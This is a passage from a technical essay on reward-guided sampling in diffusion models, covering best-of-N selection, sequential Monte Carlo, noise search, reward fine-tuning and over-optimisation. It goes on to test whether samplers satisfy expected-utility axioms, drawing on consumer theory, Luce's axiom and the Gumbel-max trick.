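| Average reward | 0 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 1 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Share of outputs with reward below 1 | 84% | 6% | 18% |
| Share of outputs with reward above 3 | 0.1% | 2% | 14% |

The Gibbs principle implies that the tilt has the highest average reward possible at this divergence. Best-of-16 reaches 92 per cent of that average, with fewer poor outputs and fewer outstanding ones than the tilt. A user who minds bad images more than they value excellent ones might reasonably prefer best-of-16.

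Best-of-$N$ exactly maximises the expected value of $\log F(x)$ minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. This follows because $F^{N-1} = \exp((N-1)\log F)$, so the winner's distribution is the base tilted by $\log F(x)$. Best-of-$N$ does not maximise the reward itself, with or without a KL penalty. $\log F(x)$ is the logarithm of an item's percentile rank among the base model's outputs. It depends only on the order of the rewards, so replacing every reward by its cube changes nothing, whereas doubling every reward in an exponential tilt has the same effect as halving $\beta$. It also depends on the base, because an item can be in the top tenth of one model's outputs and in the bottom half of another's.

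### Selecting during the run

Best-of-16 sampling generates sixteen images and discards fifteen. A sampler can instead use the same computation during generation, by drawing $K$ versions of the fresh noise at each step, estimating the clean item that each would lead to, and continuing from the version with the highest score. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories*, show that for small steps the gain from one such choice is the sensitivity of the final reward to the noise at that step, multiplied by the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, which is 1.77 for $K = 16$.

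For the same computation, selecting at every step can move the outputs much farther from the base model than selecting at the end. Suppose the noises in 50 steps contribute equally and independently to a final reward with standard deviation 1, so each contributes a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{50}$. Choosing the best of 16 at every step raises the reward by $50 \times 1.77/\sqrt{50} \approx 12.5$, compared with 1.77 for choosing among 16 finished items. Both methods use 800 network evaluations. With selection at every step, the divergence from the base model, measured over whole runs, is 1.84 nats per step, or about 92 nats in total. No real reward stays linear over such a range, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

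In practice, sampling steps differ in sensitivity, and which steps are most sensitive varies between model families. Cao and colleagues allocate more candidates to the sensitive steps. Their schedule used 20 to 50 per cent fewer evaluations to reach the same scores as an even allocation.

This greedy selection puts no price on departure from the base. Sequential Monte Carlo does, by keeping a whole population of partial samples, called particles. Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff in Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, describe the usual form as a cycle:

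1. Move every particle one denoising step with the unmodified model.
2. Estimate the clean item behind each particle and compute its reward $r_t$.
3. Give each particle the weight $\exp[(r_t - r_{\text{previous}})/\beta]$.
4. Draw a new population from the old one with probabilities proportional to the weights, so that promising particles multiply and others vanish.

The differences in the exponent sum to $r(x_0)/\beta$ over a run, which gives the factor $\exp(r(x_0)/\beta)$ in the tilted distribution. The method therefore comes closer to sampling that distribution as the population grows.

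With a practical number of particles, the timing of resampling matters. Early estimates of the clean image are blurry, and reward models trained on sharp pictures score them unreliably. By the time the rewards are reliable, the composition has settled and resampling can change little. Su and colleagues therefore start with many particles, reduce their number during sampling, and phase in the reward.

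The theory justifies the population of final particles, but their algorithm returns only the particle with the highest reward, which changes the objective again. If the rewards of the final particles were independent draws from the tilted distribution in the table above, the best of four would average about 2.95, compared with 1.92 for a single draw.

### Searching the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the image, so one can search for images by searching over noise vectors. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as finding the noise with the highest expected reward, with no KL term. The method generates a population of images, scores them, and produces new noise vectors either by recombining and mutating the successful ones or by shifting the distribution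 it draws them from. It needs only the scores, so it can use rewards that have no gradient, such as the size of a compressed file. The paper reports 55 to 76 per cent lower memory use than methods that differentiate the reward through the sampler.

Searching over the starting noise comes closer to maximising the reward itself than the earlier procedures do. The probability-flow ODE is invertible, so any image with positive density is the output of some starting noise. An unrestricted search could therefore reach almost any image, including ones that the model would practically never generate.

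Jajal and colleagues restrict the search by keeping the noise vectors near the thin shell where Gaussian samples lie, because image quality falls when a search leaves it. One version searches over rotations of an initial vector, which preserve its length. Length is a weak safeguard, though, because a rotation can turn any noise vector into any other of the same length, even the single-colour patch mentioned earlier. In practice, the limited search budget may do more than the shell to keep outputs ordinary. Most methods in the paper's main comparison ran for 15 rounds of 16 candidates, or 240 in total, and the highest of 240 independent draws from a standard normal averages only about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean.

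### Fine-tuning on the reward

All these methods pay for the reward each time they generate an item. Dai and Du point out that fine-tuning moves this cost into training, by fitting the model to the combination of base and reward. Black and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning in 2023. They treated each denoising step as a decision and the finished image as the point at which the reward arrives. The update follows

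$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x_0) \sum_t \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) \right],$$

which makes the steps of high-reward runs more probable. Here training maximises the reward explicitly, and the finished sampler computes no reward at all. It follows its new field in the same way as before.

Without a penalty, a model that returned the same top-scoring image every time would be optimal. A KL penalty over whole runs is easy to add because the old and new steps are Gaussians with the same variance $s_t^2$. The divergence of one step is therefore the squared distance between their means divided by $2s_t^2$. With this penalty, the training problem is the control problem of the earlier section with a chosen reward.

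Even perfect training on this penalised problem does not always produce the tilted distribution that the Gibbs principle describes, because training changes the sampling steps but not the distribution of the starting noise. Suppose that the base outputs are standard normal, that they have correlation $\rho$ with the starting noise, and that $r(x) = x$. The tilted distribution then has mean $1/\beta$, while the optimal fine-tuned distribution has mean $(1-\rho^2)/\beta$. The two agree when the sampler adds enough fresh noise to make its output effectively independent of the starting noise, as the reverse SDE does over a long run. At $\rho = 0.5$, the fine-tuned mean is a quarter smaller than the tilted mean, and for a nearly deterministic sampler it is close to zero.

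### When the reward rises and the images get worse

A reward model only approximates what people want, and pushing it too far makes outputs worse by other standards, which researchers call over-optimisation. Guo and colleagues saw a version of this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. As the reward increased over successive rounds, detailed photographic scenes gave way to abstract, stylised pictures. Stronger guidance led to higher final rewards. Their reward was an image classifier with a randomly initialised last layer, so it was unrelated to quality. In their simulations, the refitting that removed the penalty also moved the outputs farther outside the data subspace.

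Loss of diversity also appears in the 2025 work. Taken at face value, the figures of Xu and colleagues imply that the spread of DPS restorations was about a ninth of StableSR's at the only weight that gave good images. Jajal and colleagues report that their genetic algorithms tended to converge too early because the population lost diversity.

The effect of a KL penalty can be calculated in a simple model. Suppose the reward $x$ has a standard normal base distribution, and the true quality is $x - x^2/6$, which is close to the reward near zero but decreases beyond $x = 3$. Under the exponential tilt $e^{x/\beta}$, the outputs have mean $m = 1/\beta$ and variance 1, so their average quality is $m - (m^2+1)/6$.

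| $\beta$ | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 0 | −0.17 |
| 0.52 | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 0.17 | 6 | −0.17 |
| 0.10 | 10 | −6.83 |

Halving $\beta$ from a third to a sixth doubles the reward but loses the entire gain in quality. The penalty therefore helps only if $\beta$ is well chosen, and one cannot tell from the reward when to stop lowering it. Best-of-16 reaches an average quality of 1.20, slightly better than the tilt at the same divergence, because it produces fewer extreme outputs.

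A KL penalty does not guarantee variety, because the objective approaches pure reward maximisation as $\beta$ shrinks. If two kinds of image are equally common under the original model but differ in reward by 1, tilting the distribution with $\beta = 0.1$ produces about 22,000 images of the better kind for each one of the worse. A user who considers the reward difference trivial would call this a collapse, even though it is the exact optimum of the penalised objective.

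### Planning with a return

A diffusion model can also generate plans. In 2022, Janner and colleagues trained one on recorded trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions. They guided it with the gradient of the predicted return, the total reward along the trajectory. The controller carries out the first action of the generated plan, observes the new state and plans again. Dai and Du describe the same approach in terms of energies. One energy represents plausible robot movements, others represent the destination and the obstacles, and the planner adds them together without training a new model for each task. They caution that success depends on the accuracy of the components and on their relative scales. Many other diffusion-based robot controllers imitate demonstrations and use no return.

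Planning exposes a problem that does not arise with pictures. A model of trajectories generates the results of actions along with the actions themselves, and tilting it by the return makes lucky results more probable too. Suppose that a safe action always yields a return of 1, while a risky one yields 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The expected return of the risky action is only 0.3. If the base contains both equally often, a tilt with $\beta = 0.5$ gives them weights of

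$$e^{2} \approx 7.4 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1\,e^{6} + 0.9 \approx 41.2.$$

About 85 per cent of the sampled plans then choose the risky action, and 98 per cent of those plans contain the lucky result, although in reality it still occurs only one time in ten.

The tilted distribution is optimal for the penalised objective over trajectories, but that objective allows the planner to change the odds of an action's results, subject to a penalty. A robot cannot change those odds. Some planners condition on a high return, which leads to the same error. For example, conditioning on a return of 3 would select the risky action every time. The error disappears when each action has only one possible result. When results are random, the planner has to tilt only the choice of action, by an estimate of the expected return that follows it.

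### Swapping the reward

If a scalar steers the outputs, changing the scalar should change them predictably while the base model stays fixed. For example, Jajal and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 3 by brightness, colour saturation and file size over 14 rounds of search, and the chosen measure moved in the intended direction without any change to the network. Cao and colleagues also include average brightness and compressed size among their verifiers.

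A stricter test would also fix the prompt and the set of starting noises, then compare a reward $r$ with its negative and with a constant. Under a constant reward, an exact method should return the base distribution. If $r$ has a standard normal distribution across base samples, best-of-16 should raise the average $r$ by 1.77 when selecting on $r$ and lower it by 1.77 when selecting on $-r$.

For samplers that reach the tilted distribution, the test can recover the rewards themselves. With the same base and the same $\beta$, the outputs under two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ satisfy

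$$\frac{q_1(x)}{q_2(x)} \propto \exp\left( \frac{r_1(x) - r_2(x)}{\beta} \right).$$

The base density cancels, so the comparison isolates what the reward contributed. If $r_2$ is constant, the ratio gives $r_1/\beta$ up to an added constant. The same comparison for best-of-$N$ recovers only how the reward ranks the outputs.

File size is a particularly informative reward because Karczewski and colleagues found that images with small files tend to have high density under the model. If that holds for Stable Diffusion 3, searching for small files leads towards images that are more probable under the model, and searching for large files leads away from them. The learned log-density is the same in both searches, so it cannot explain why their results differ.

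## The axioms of expected utility applied to a sampler

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes an agent that chooses between pairs of lotteries. Its four conditions (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) restrict which combinations of choices the agent can make. An engineer who attaches a reward to a sampler supplies a utility function. A plain diffusion model has no reward or guidance, so a utility function would have to come from the model's own behaviour.

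### Outcomes without options

The outcomes are the finished images, but an unguided sampler never chooses between two images or between two lotteries over images. It receives a noise vector and returns an image. Its outputs follow a single lottery, the model's own distribution, so they reveal no preference for that lottery over any other.

Training selects among the distributions that the network could produce with different weights. The sampler runs after that selection, so those distributions are not options for the sampler.

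A program could build a menu around a sampler by discarding every output except two particular images and recording which of the two comes up. This resembles a choice between outcomes, but still not between lotteries. The theorem builds a utility function from the odds at which a chooser is indifferent, and a sampler has no input for questions about odds. A diffusion model that generates text could write an answer to such a question, but the answer would depend on the text it learned from. Two such models could give opposite answers while using identical sampling procedures, so the answers would not show what sampling maximises.

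Strictly, the four conditions have nothing to apply to. One can still use them by first proposing a ranking, then checking whether it meets the conditions and whether the sampler acts on it.

### Completeness and transitivity

Any scalar ranks outcomes completely and without cycles. Average brightness and compressed file size both do this, as does log-density once the coordinates are fixed. Meeting these two conditions is therefore no evidence that a scalar plays a role in the sampler.

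An accurate sampler does not maximise log-density. If it did, with every image available, it would return the highest-density image every time, but it almost never returns anything close to that image.

The ranking also changes during a run. In the earlier example, with data at −1 and +1, the density when $\sigma_t = 1$ is 0.242 at zero and 0.226 at +1, so zero ranks higher. When $\sigma_t = 0.5$, the densities are 0.108 and 0.399, so +1 ranks higher. A trader who used the current ranking would swap +1 for zero early in the run, swap back later, and count both trades as gains, as a person whose tastes changed might do. Each ranking is complete and transitive by itself, but the theorem assumes a single fixed ranking.

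A better candidate ranks whole distributions instead of images. It scores each distribution by the expected log-density of its samples under the data distribution, plus its entropy. Each score is a single number, so the ranking is complete and transitive wherever the score is finite. A correct sampler's output distribution ranks highest, so this candidate passes the test that log-density fails. Any violation of the axioms must therefore be of independence or continuity.

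### Does circulation amount to cyclic preference?

Trained networks output fields that are not exact gradients. If one reads such a field as showing which small changes would improve an image, then every step around a loop along which the field always points forwards would be an improvement, yet the loop would end at the image where it began. This looks like a cyclic preference.

Economists have studied the same problem in consumers. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) describes a consumer by a vector $g(x)$ of the values they attach to each good while holding the bundle $x$. Only the ratios between these values matter. If tea has value 2 and coffee has value 1, the consumer will trade small amounts of coffee for tea at a rate of up to two units of coffee per unit of tea. A small change $v$ is an improvement if $g(x) \cdot v >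 0$. A Ville curve is a closed path on which every step is an improvement, and Ville's axiom states that no such path exists.

For continuous fields $g$, Hosoya proves that Ville's axiom holds exactly when the natural ranking built from $g$ is transitive. The ranking then has a utility function $u$ and, if $g$ is smooth, $\nabla u(x) = \lambda(x)\, g(x)$ for some positive factor $\lambda(x)$. Hosoya also recounts Samuelson's 1950 argument about a consumer who is indifferent between bundles $x$ and $y$, between $y$ and $z$, and between $z$ and a smaller copy of $x$. Samuelson called such a person "easily cheated", since three trades, each acceptable to the consumer, leave them with less of everything.

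A related test uses demand, which is easier to observe than values. Let $d_i$ be the quantity of good $i$ that a consumer buys, $a_j$ the price of good $j$ and $m$ the consumer's income. The Slutsky matrix has the entries

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\partial d_i}{\partial a_j} + d_j\, \frac{\partial d_i}{\partial m}.$$

Each entry of the matrix is how much a higher price for good $j$ changes purchases of good $i$ when the consumer also receives just enough extra income to afford the old bundle. *The “Integrability Problem”* (Border, 2003) sets out a theorem that Hurwicz and Uzawa proved in 1971. Some utility function generates the demand if the consumer spends the whole budget, the matrix is symmetric and negative semidefinite, and demand is suitably smooth and bounded in its response to income. For instance, a shopper who always spends two fifths of the budget on tea and the rest on coffee acts as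 if maximising $\text{tea}^{0.4} \times \text{coffee}^{0.6}$.

Symmetry means that, once income is adjusted to compensate, a small rise in the price of tea changes coffee purchases exactly as much as the same rise in the price of coffee changes tea purchases. The exact denoiser has the same property, with pixels in place of goods. Both symmetries arise because these responses are second derivatives of a scalar function. For the shopper, that function is the minimum spending needed to reach a given utility. Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, showed that the absence of Ville cycles is equivalent to the symmetry condition, and preferred the cycle condition because its behavioural meaning is obvious.

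These results are about consumers. Applying them to a score field is a new, unestablished comparison with several weak points.

Ville's axiom is weaker than the condition that the field is a gradient. Take $g = (x_1 x_2,\; x_1^2)$ with both quantities positive. Its Jacobian is not symmetric, since $\partial g_1/\partial x_2 = x_1$ while $\partial g_2/\partial x_1 = 2x_1$. But $g$ is $x_1$ times the gradient of $x_1 x_2$, so every improvement raises $x_1 x_2$ and no cycle is possible. The asymmetric Jacobians and nonzero loop integrals that researchers have measured in diffusion models are therefore not enough to establish a cycle. Hosoya's exact test uses the asymmetry of the Jacobian for each pair of coordinates, $R_{jk} = \partial g_j/\partial x_k - \partial g_k/\partial x_j$. A gradient needs every $R_{jk}$ to be zero, while Ville's axiom needs only that every three coordinates satisfy

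$$g_i R_{jk} + g_j R_{ki} + g_k R_{ij} = 0.$$

Hosoya shows that with three or more goods, fields that pass this test are extremely rare. A network for images with hundreds of pixels that is not constrained to pass it almost certainly fails, so cycles of small improvements probably exist in trained models.

With two goods, no field of Hosoya's kind has a cycle, meaning a closed loop that runs with the field all the way round. The rotating field of the earlier example, $-x + \omega J x$, does have cycles in two dimensions, because every circle centred on the origin runs with the field. Any cycle in the plane must enclose a point where the field is zero. Hosoya's fields have no such point, because the consumer never gives a good a negative value and always values at least one. A score is zero at every peak of the density, so this argument does not apply to scores.

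A cycle also need not affect the path that the sampler takes. In the rotating example without noise, a walker can circle the origin forever, improving at every step, but a point that follows the field spirals into the centre. Hosoya proves a general result, which is roughly that every procedure that keeps making improvements reaches the consumer's stopping point exactly when Ville's axiom holds and any straight move that looks good at its end also looks good at its start. The exact score can fail the second condition even though it is a gradient, because a transitive ranking can have two peaks, and a procedure that keeps improving may stop at the wrong one. With the data at −1 and +1 and $\sigma_t = 0.5$, the score is about −1.9 at $x = -0.5$ and +1.9 at $x = 0.5$, so a move from the first point to the second looks bad at its start and good at its end.

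Samuelson's consumer loses goods by going round the cycle, but a sampler has no obvious equivalent loss. Horvat and Pfister showed that a field can contain a rotation that leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, so two networks, one with cycles and one without, can produce the same images in the same proportions. On this reading of the field, a trained model probably violates transitivity, but the violation need not make its outputs worse.

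The violation can matter a little or a lot for the ranking. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) treats pairwise comparisons as flows along the edges of a graph, and splits them into a part that comes from a score for each item and a part that goes round in cycles. Suppose voters prefer B to A by 3 points, C to B by 2, and A to C by 1. The comparisons add up to 6 round the loop, so the cyclic part is 2 on each edge. Subtracting it leaves a score of 0 for A and 1 each for B and C. The cyclic part contains 12 of the 14 units of squared preference, so these scores represent the voters badly. If the voters instead prefer C to A by 4, the cyclic part falls to about 1 per cent of the squared preference and the scores are trustworthy.

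A learned field can be split into a gradient and a remainder in the same way, and the remainder's share of the field could serve as what Jiang and colleagues call a "certificate of reliability". They also separate local inconsistencies, within groups of three items, from global ones that appear only around longer loops. A smooth field on the whole space of images can have only local inconsistencies, because every loop can be filled with tiny squares. Jiang and colleagues loosely interpret local inconsistency as making the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th items doubtful, but not that of the 4th, 60th and 100th. If the same holds for score fields, a network with a small remainder still ranks very different images consistently at a given noise level.

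### Independence

Expected utility is linear in probabilities. If $U(p)$ is the expected utility of lottery $p$, then for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$U(\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q) = \lambda\, U(p) + (1-\lambda)\, U(q).$$

The right-hand side lies between $U(p)$ and $U(q)$, so no mixture is better than the better of its two parts. The independence condition leads to the same conclusion directly. If A and B are equally good, mixing each of them half and half with B must give equally good results. Mixing A with B gives a coin toss between the two, and mixing B with itself gives B, so the coin toss is as good as B. A person who maximises expected utility may therefore toss a coin between equally good options, but never gains by doing so.

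Suppose a sampler could return any single image every time, but returns different images instead. It maximises expected utility only if all the images it returns have the same utility and no available image has more.

Some utility functions make the first alternative true. One such function assigns 1 to every realistic image and 0 to every other image. The expected utility of a distribution is the share of realistic images in it, which is 1 for a perfect sampler. All four conditions hold, and the function is not constant, because it gives photographs a higher utility than static.

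However, a utility function that is flat across realistic images does not predict how often each kind of image appears. If a tenth of the training images show dogs and the rest show cats, then 10,000 outputs of an accurate model will contain about 1,000 dogs, give or take 30. Under the flat utility, 10,000 dogs or none would be just as good. Retraining the model on data with the proportions reversed would reverse the proportions in its outputs but leave the utility function unchanged. One could add a random rule for breaking ties, but that rule would then contain everything the model learned about how common each kind of image is.

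The two accounts also differ on the effect of a small reward, such as an extra 0.1 added to the utility of every dog. A chooser who was previously indifferent should now choose only dogs. A sampler that produces the tilted distribution with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of a dog by $e^{0.1}$, which raises the share of dogs from 10 per cent to 10.9 per cent.

### Choosers who want to randomise

The best defence of a utility function drops the independence axiom and keeps the others. People do sometimes randomise on purpose. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) cites an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which subjects faced the same choice several times in a row and knew it would repeat. A large majority changed their answer between repetitions, and 29 per cent paid for a coin toss to decide. Many said they didn't know which option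 was best and didn't want to commit to one.

Random choice can come from stable preferences over lotteries if the chooser ranks some mixture of lotteries above every lottery in it. Economists trace this idea to Machina (1985), *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) builds a general model on it. In the model, the chooser considers every lottery it could create by randomising over the available options, and picks the best according to a complete and transitive ranking. It randomises because it prefers the resulting lottery, not because it enjoys randomising.

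Fudenberg and colleagues give a more specific formula. Their chooser selects the probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_z \left[\, u(z)\, p(z) - c(p(z)) \,\right],$$

where $u(z)$ is the utility of item $z$ and $c$ is a convex cost. The most common cost is $c(p) = \eta\, p \log p$, which adds $\eta$ times the entropy to the expected utility. With $\eta = 1$ and the log-probability under the data as the utility, the best distribution is the data distribution. So the objective that a correct sampler maximises belongs to a family that economists already use to describe people.

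The table shows how this objective conflicts with independence. Outputs A and B each have value 1, C has value 1.5, and entropy has weight 1.

| Lottery | Average value | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 1 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| C for certain | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fair coin between A and C | 1.25 | 0.69 | 1.94 |

A and B are each worth 1, so independence requires the coin flip between them to be worth exactly 1, but under the objective it is worth 1.69. The objective can also reverse a strict preference. C for certain is preferred to A for certain, because C is worth 1.5 and A is worth 1. Mixing each of them half and half with C reverses that order, because the first mixture is still C for certain, worth 1.5, while the second is the coin flip between A and C, worth 1.94.

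Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that someone might have such preferences because randomising hedges against uncertainty about their own tastes. In their model, each item has an extra, unknown utility $\varepsilon$. The person fears that Nature will choose these extras to do the most damage, but lowering an extra is costly for Nature. For the entropy cost with $\eta = 1$, Nature's best choice is $\varepsilon = -\log p(z)$. The extra on A is therefore zero if the person picks A for certain, but A and B each keep an extra of 0.69 if the person tosses a coin between them.

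A plain sampler has nothing to hedge against, because its computation includes no uncertainty about tastes and no opponent. Its outputs vary because its training data vary. The formula still fits, as formulas in economics often do even when the psychological story behind them is false. The mismatch is therefore evidence against the hedging motive, but not against the objective.

The two theories of randomising also differ in their predictions, and a sampler fits only that of Fudenberg and colleagues. Suppose A is 1 pound and C is 1.50 pounds. The chooser of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues always takes C, because their model rules out a lottery when another is plainly better. The entropy objective is highest when A is chosen 38 per cent of the time and C 62 per cent. The theories also differ when an item is removed from the menu. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, the chance of picking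 any remaining item never falls. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that their chooser must sometimes break this rule, unless all the randomness comes from breaking ties. Two options may be attractive only as a pair, so removing one makes the other less attractive. An exact sampler never breaks the rule, because when it has to avoid certain images, the probabilities of all the others rise in proportion.

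The wider framework still gives a complete and transitive ranking of distributions, with the sampler's own distribution at the top. Each outcome still has a number $u$, but the average of $u$ no longer decides which distribution is best, because the value of an outcome now also depends on how often it occurs. A slight increase in the probability of output $z$ changes the objective at the rate $u(z) - \log p(z)$, minus a constant, so the same photograph is worth less when it is common. At the optimum this rate is equal for all outputs. In the example with A and C, before subtracting the constant, it is $1 + 0.97 = 1.97$ for A and $1.5 + 0.47 = 1.97$ for C.

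The unit of utility is also no longer arbitrary. Doubling every $u$ while keeping the weight on entropy at 1 squares the odds between outputs, as doubling every energy would.

An observer also cannot recover the utilities from an unguided sampler. The results of Fudenberg and colleagues rely on choices from many menus, and an unguided sampler has only one, so any set of positive probabilities is optimal for some $u$, whatever the cost function. If a model produces cats 90 per cent of the time and dogs 10 per cent, the entropy cost implies that the utility of a cat is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ higher than that of a dog. With the cost $c(p) = -\log p$, which John Harsanyi used in game theory, the difference is 8.9, and the observed frequencies fit both cost functions equally well.

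### Continuity and impossible images

Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Log-density violates this condition as a utility function whenever C has zero density, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Any mixture that includes a chance of C then has an expected utility of minus infinity and is worse than B. The only other option is A for certain, which is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

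Independence fails at the same point. A is better than B, but a coin toss between A and C and a coin toss between B and C both have an expected utility of minus infinity. Likewise, a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of an impossible image ranks equal to one with a 99 per cent chance.

While any noise remains, every image has positive density, so the condition holds, but it gets gradually closer to failing as the noise disappears. Suppose the data consist of separate images, that A is $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as common as B, and that C is an unrealistic image at distance 1 from A and much farther from everything else. At a small noise level $\sigma_t$, C's log-density is about $1/(2\sigma_t^2)$ lower than A's. The mixture of A and C that is exactly as good as B then contains C with probability $20\,\sigma_t^2$. That probability is 20 per cent at $\sigma_t = 0.1$, 0.2 per cent at $\sigma_t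 = 0.01$ and zero in the limit.

Adding entropy to the objective does not help. The objective then equals minus the KL divergence from the data distribution, which is minus infinity for any sampler that returns an image with zero probability under that distribution, even once in a billion outputs. Such a sampler gets the same score as one that returns only static.

Using a different function of probability as the utility avoids the infinity. Suppose image A has probability 0.6, B has 0.3 and C has 0. If the utility is the probability itself, a lottery with equal chances of A and C is exactly as good as B. If it is the square root of the probability, the lottery needs a 71 per cent chance of A. If it is the logarithm, C has a utility of minus infinity, so no lottery between A and C is as good as B. All three functions rank the images in the same order and differ only in how they rank lotteries,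 and unguided sampling never involves a choice between lotteries.

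## Sampling read as choice with random utility

A commuter who drives on some mornings and takes the bus on others may still be choosing the best option every time. Economists describe such variation with random utility. On each occasion, the utility of option $x$ is

$$U(x) = u(x) + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $u(x)$ is stable and $\varepsilon(x)$ is a random part, such as mood or weather, that changes from day to day. The commuter takes the option with the highest $U$. Unlike the choosers who value entropy, this one never wants to randomise, and only the tastes vary.

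Choice with random utility is the translation of sampling into decision theory most favourable to the idea of a utility function. Under a standard construction, every exact sample maximises a random utility.

### Luce's axiom and the logit model

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule for how choice probabilities should change with the menu. Let $p(a,A)$ be the probability of choosing $a$ from menu $A$, and let $p(B,A)$ be the probability that the choice from $A$ falls in a smaller menu $B$. For any $a$ in $B$, Luce's choice axiom requires

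$$p(a,A) = p(a,B)\; p(B,A).$$

As Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, explain, this is equivalent to constant odds: the ratio between the probabilities of $a$ and $b$ is the same in every menu that contains both. If every option also has some chance against every other, the probabilities take the logit form

$$p(a,A) = \frac{e^{\alpha(a)}}{\sum_{b \in A} e^{\alpha(b)}}$$

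for some function $\alpha$.

If a menu is shrunk by conditioning a fixed distribution, the resulting probabilities obey Luce's axiom. For example, take three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing the third and dividing the other two by 0.8 gives 0.625 and 0.375, which keeps their ratio at 5 to 3. Luce noticed that his axiom is formally the chain rule of conditional probability. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) extends the equivalence to infinite menus, provided that the intersection of any two overlapping menus is also a menu.

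Many images have zero probability, so the logit form does not quite fit them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, without the positivity assumption, the axiom describes a choice in two stages. A stable preference first picks out the best options on the menu, and the numbers $e^{\alpha}$ then set the odds among those that tie. When a utility function $u$ represents the preference, the same rule is the limit of random utility with a stable part

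$$\frac{u(a)}{\lambda} + \alpha(a)$$

as $\lambda$ goes to zero. They suggest that $\alpha$ may capture information that has no bearing on how good an option is but still affects the choice.

A dataset with a little noise added has exactly this form. Suppose the data are a few images, far apart, with different shares. At a small noise level $\sigma$, the log-density at $x$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{d(x)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log w(x),$$

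where $d(x)$ is the distance to the nearest data image and $w(x)$ is that image's share. So $\lambda = 2\sigma^2$, the utility is $-d^2$, and $\alpha$ is the log of the share. Two data images with shares of 90 and 10 per cent tie on distance, and their odds are 9 to 1. Now compare an image at distance 1 from the rare one with an image at distance 2 from the common one. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the nearer image is favoured by about 45 to 1, and the odds grow without limit as the noise falls.

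The utility here is closeness to real images. Like the flat utility discussed earlier, it assigns the same value to every real image, so the tie-breaking determines how often each one is sampled.

### Adding noise and taking the largest

The random term that produces the logit form has a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below $g$ is $\exp(-e^{-g})$. The Gumbel-max trick adds an independent draw $G_i$ to each log-probability and returns the item with the largest total, $U_i = \log p_i + G_i$. The probability that $U_i$ stays below $u$ is $\exp(-p_i e^{-u})$. For item $i$ to win with a total of $u$, all the other totals must lie below $u$, so

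$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int p_i e^{-u} \prod_j \exp(-p_j e^{-u})\, du = p_i \int e^{-u} \exp(-e^{-u})\, du = p_i.$$

The product simplifies because the probabilities add up to 1, and the last integral is 1 because its integrand is the Gumbel density.

With the three outcomes above, the log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. If the noise draws are 0.2, 1.1 and 0.4, the totals are −0.49, −0.10 and −1.21, and the second outcome wins because it has the highest total. It still wins without the third outcome, and the first wins without the second. Each set of draws therefore gives a complete, consistent ranking of the outcomes, and only which ranking applies is random.

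So every sample from a finite distribution exactly maximises a random scalar. In a large space, though, most of that scalar is noise. If the roughly $10^{5{,}180}$ pictures implied by Guth and colleagues' entropy estimate were all equally likely, each would have a log-probability of about −11,927. The largest total of log-probability and noise averages 0.58, so the selected picture's noise draw has to be near +11,928, about 9,300 standard deviations above the mean.

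Maddison, Tarlow and Minka (2014), in *A\* Sampling*, also prove that the winning total is independent of which item wins. On average, a rare kind of image therefore wins with the same utility as a common kind, and an observer who sees the output learns nothing about how high its utility was.

### Perturbed energies and continuous spaces

The trick also works with energies, because adding the same unknown constant to every total does not change their ranking. Perturb-and-MAP methods use this idea, where MAP (maximum a posteriori) means the most probable configuration. They add noise to the energies and use an optimiser to find the configuration with the lowest perturbed energy.

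An exact version needs a separate draw for every configuration, or about $10^{9{,}860}$ draws for small greyscale pictures. Drawing noise for each value of each pixel takes far fewer draws but changes the distribution. Suppose two pixels are always equal, both white with probability 0.75 and both black with probability 0.25. With separate noise for each pixel, they come out white only 68 per cent of the time. With 784 pixels that are always equal, the figure is 51 per cent, because the summed noise is much larger than the difference in energy. *Lost Relatives of the Gumbel Trick* (2017) recounts how Hazan and colleagues used perturbations that need fewer draws in 2013 to sample the variables one at a time, with an option to reject a sample.

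A continuous space has infinitely many points, and infinitely many independent draws have no largest value. Maddison and colleagues replace these draws with a Gumbel process, which gives each region a random maximum. A region's maximum is a Gumbel draw shifted by the log of the region's total probability. Regions that don't overlap have independent maxima, and the maximum of two regions combined is the larger of their two maxima.

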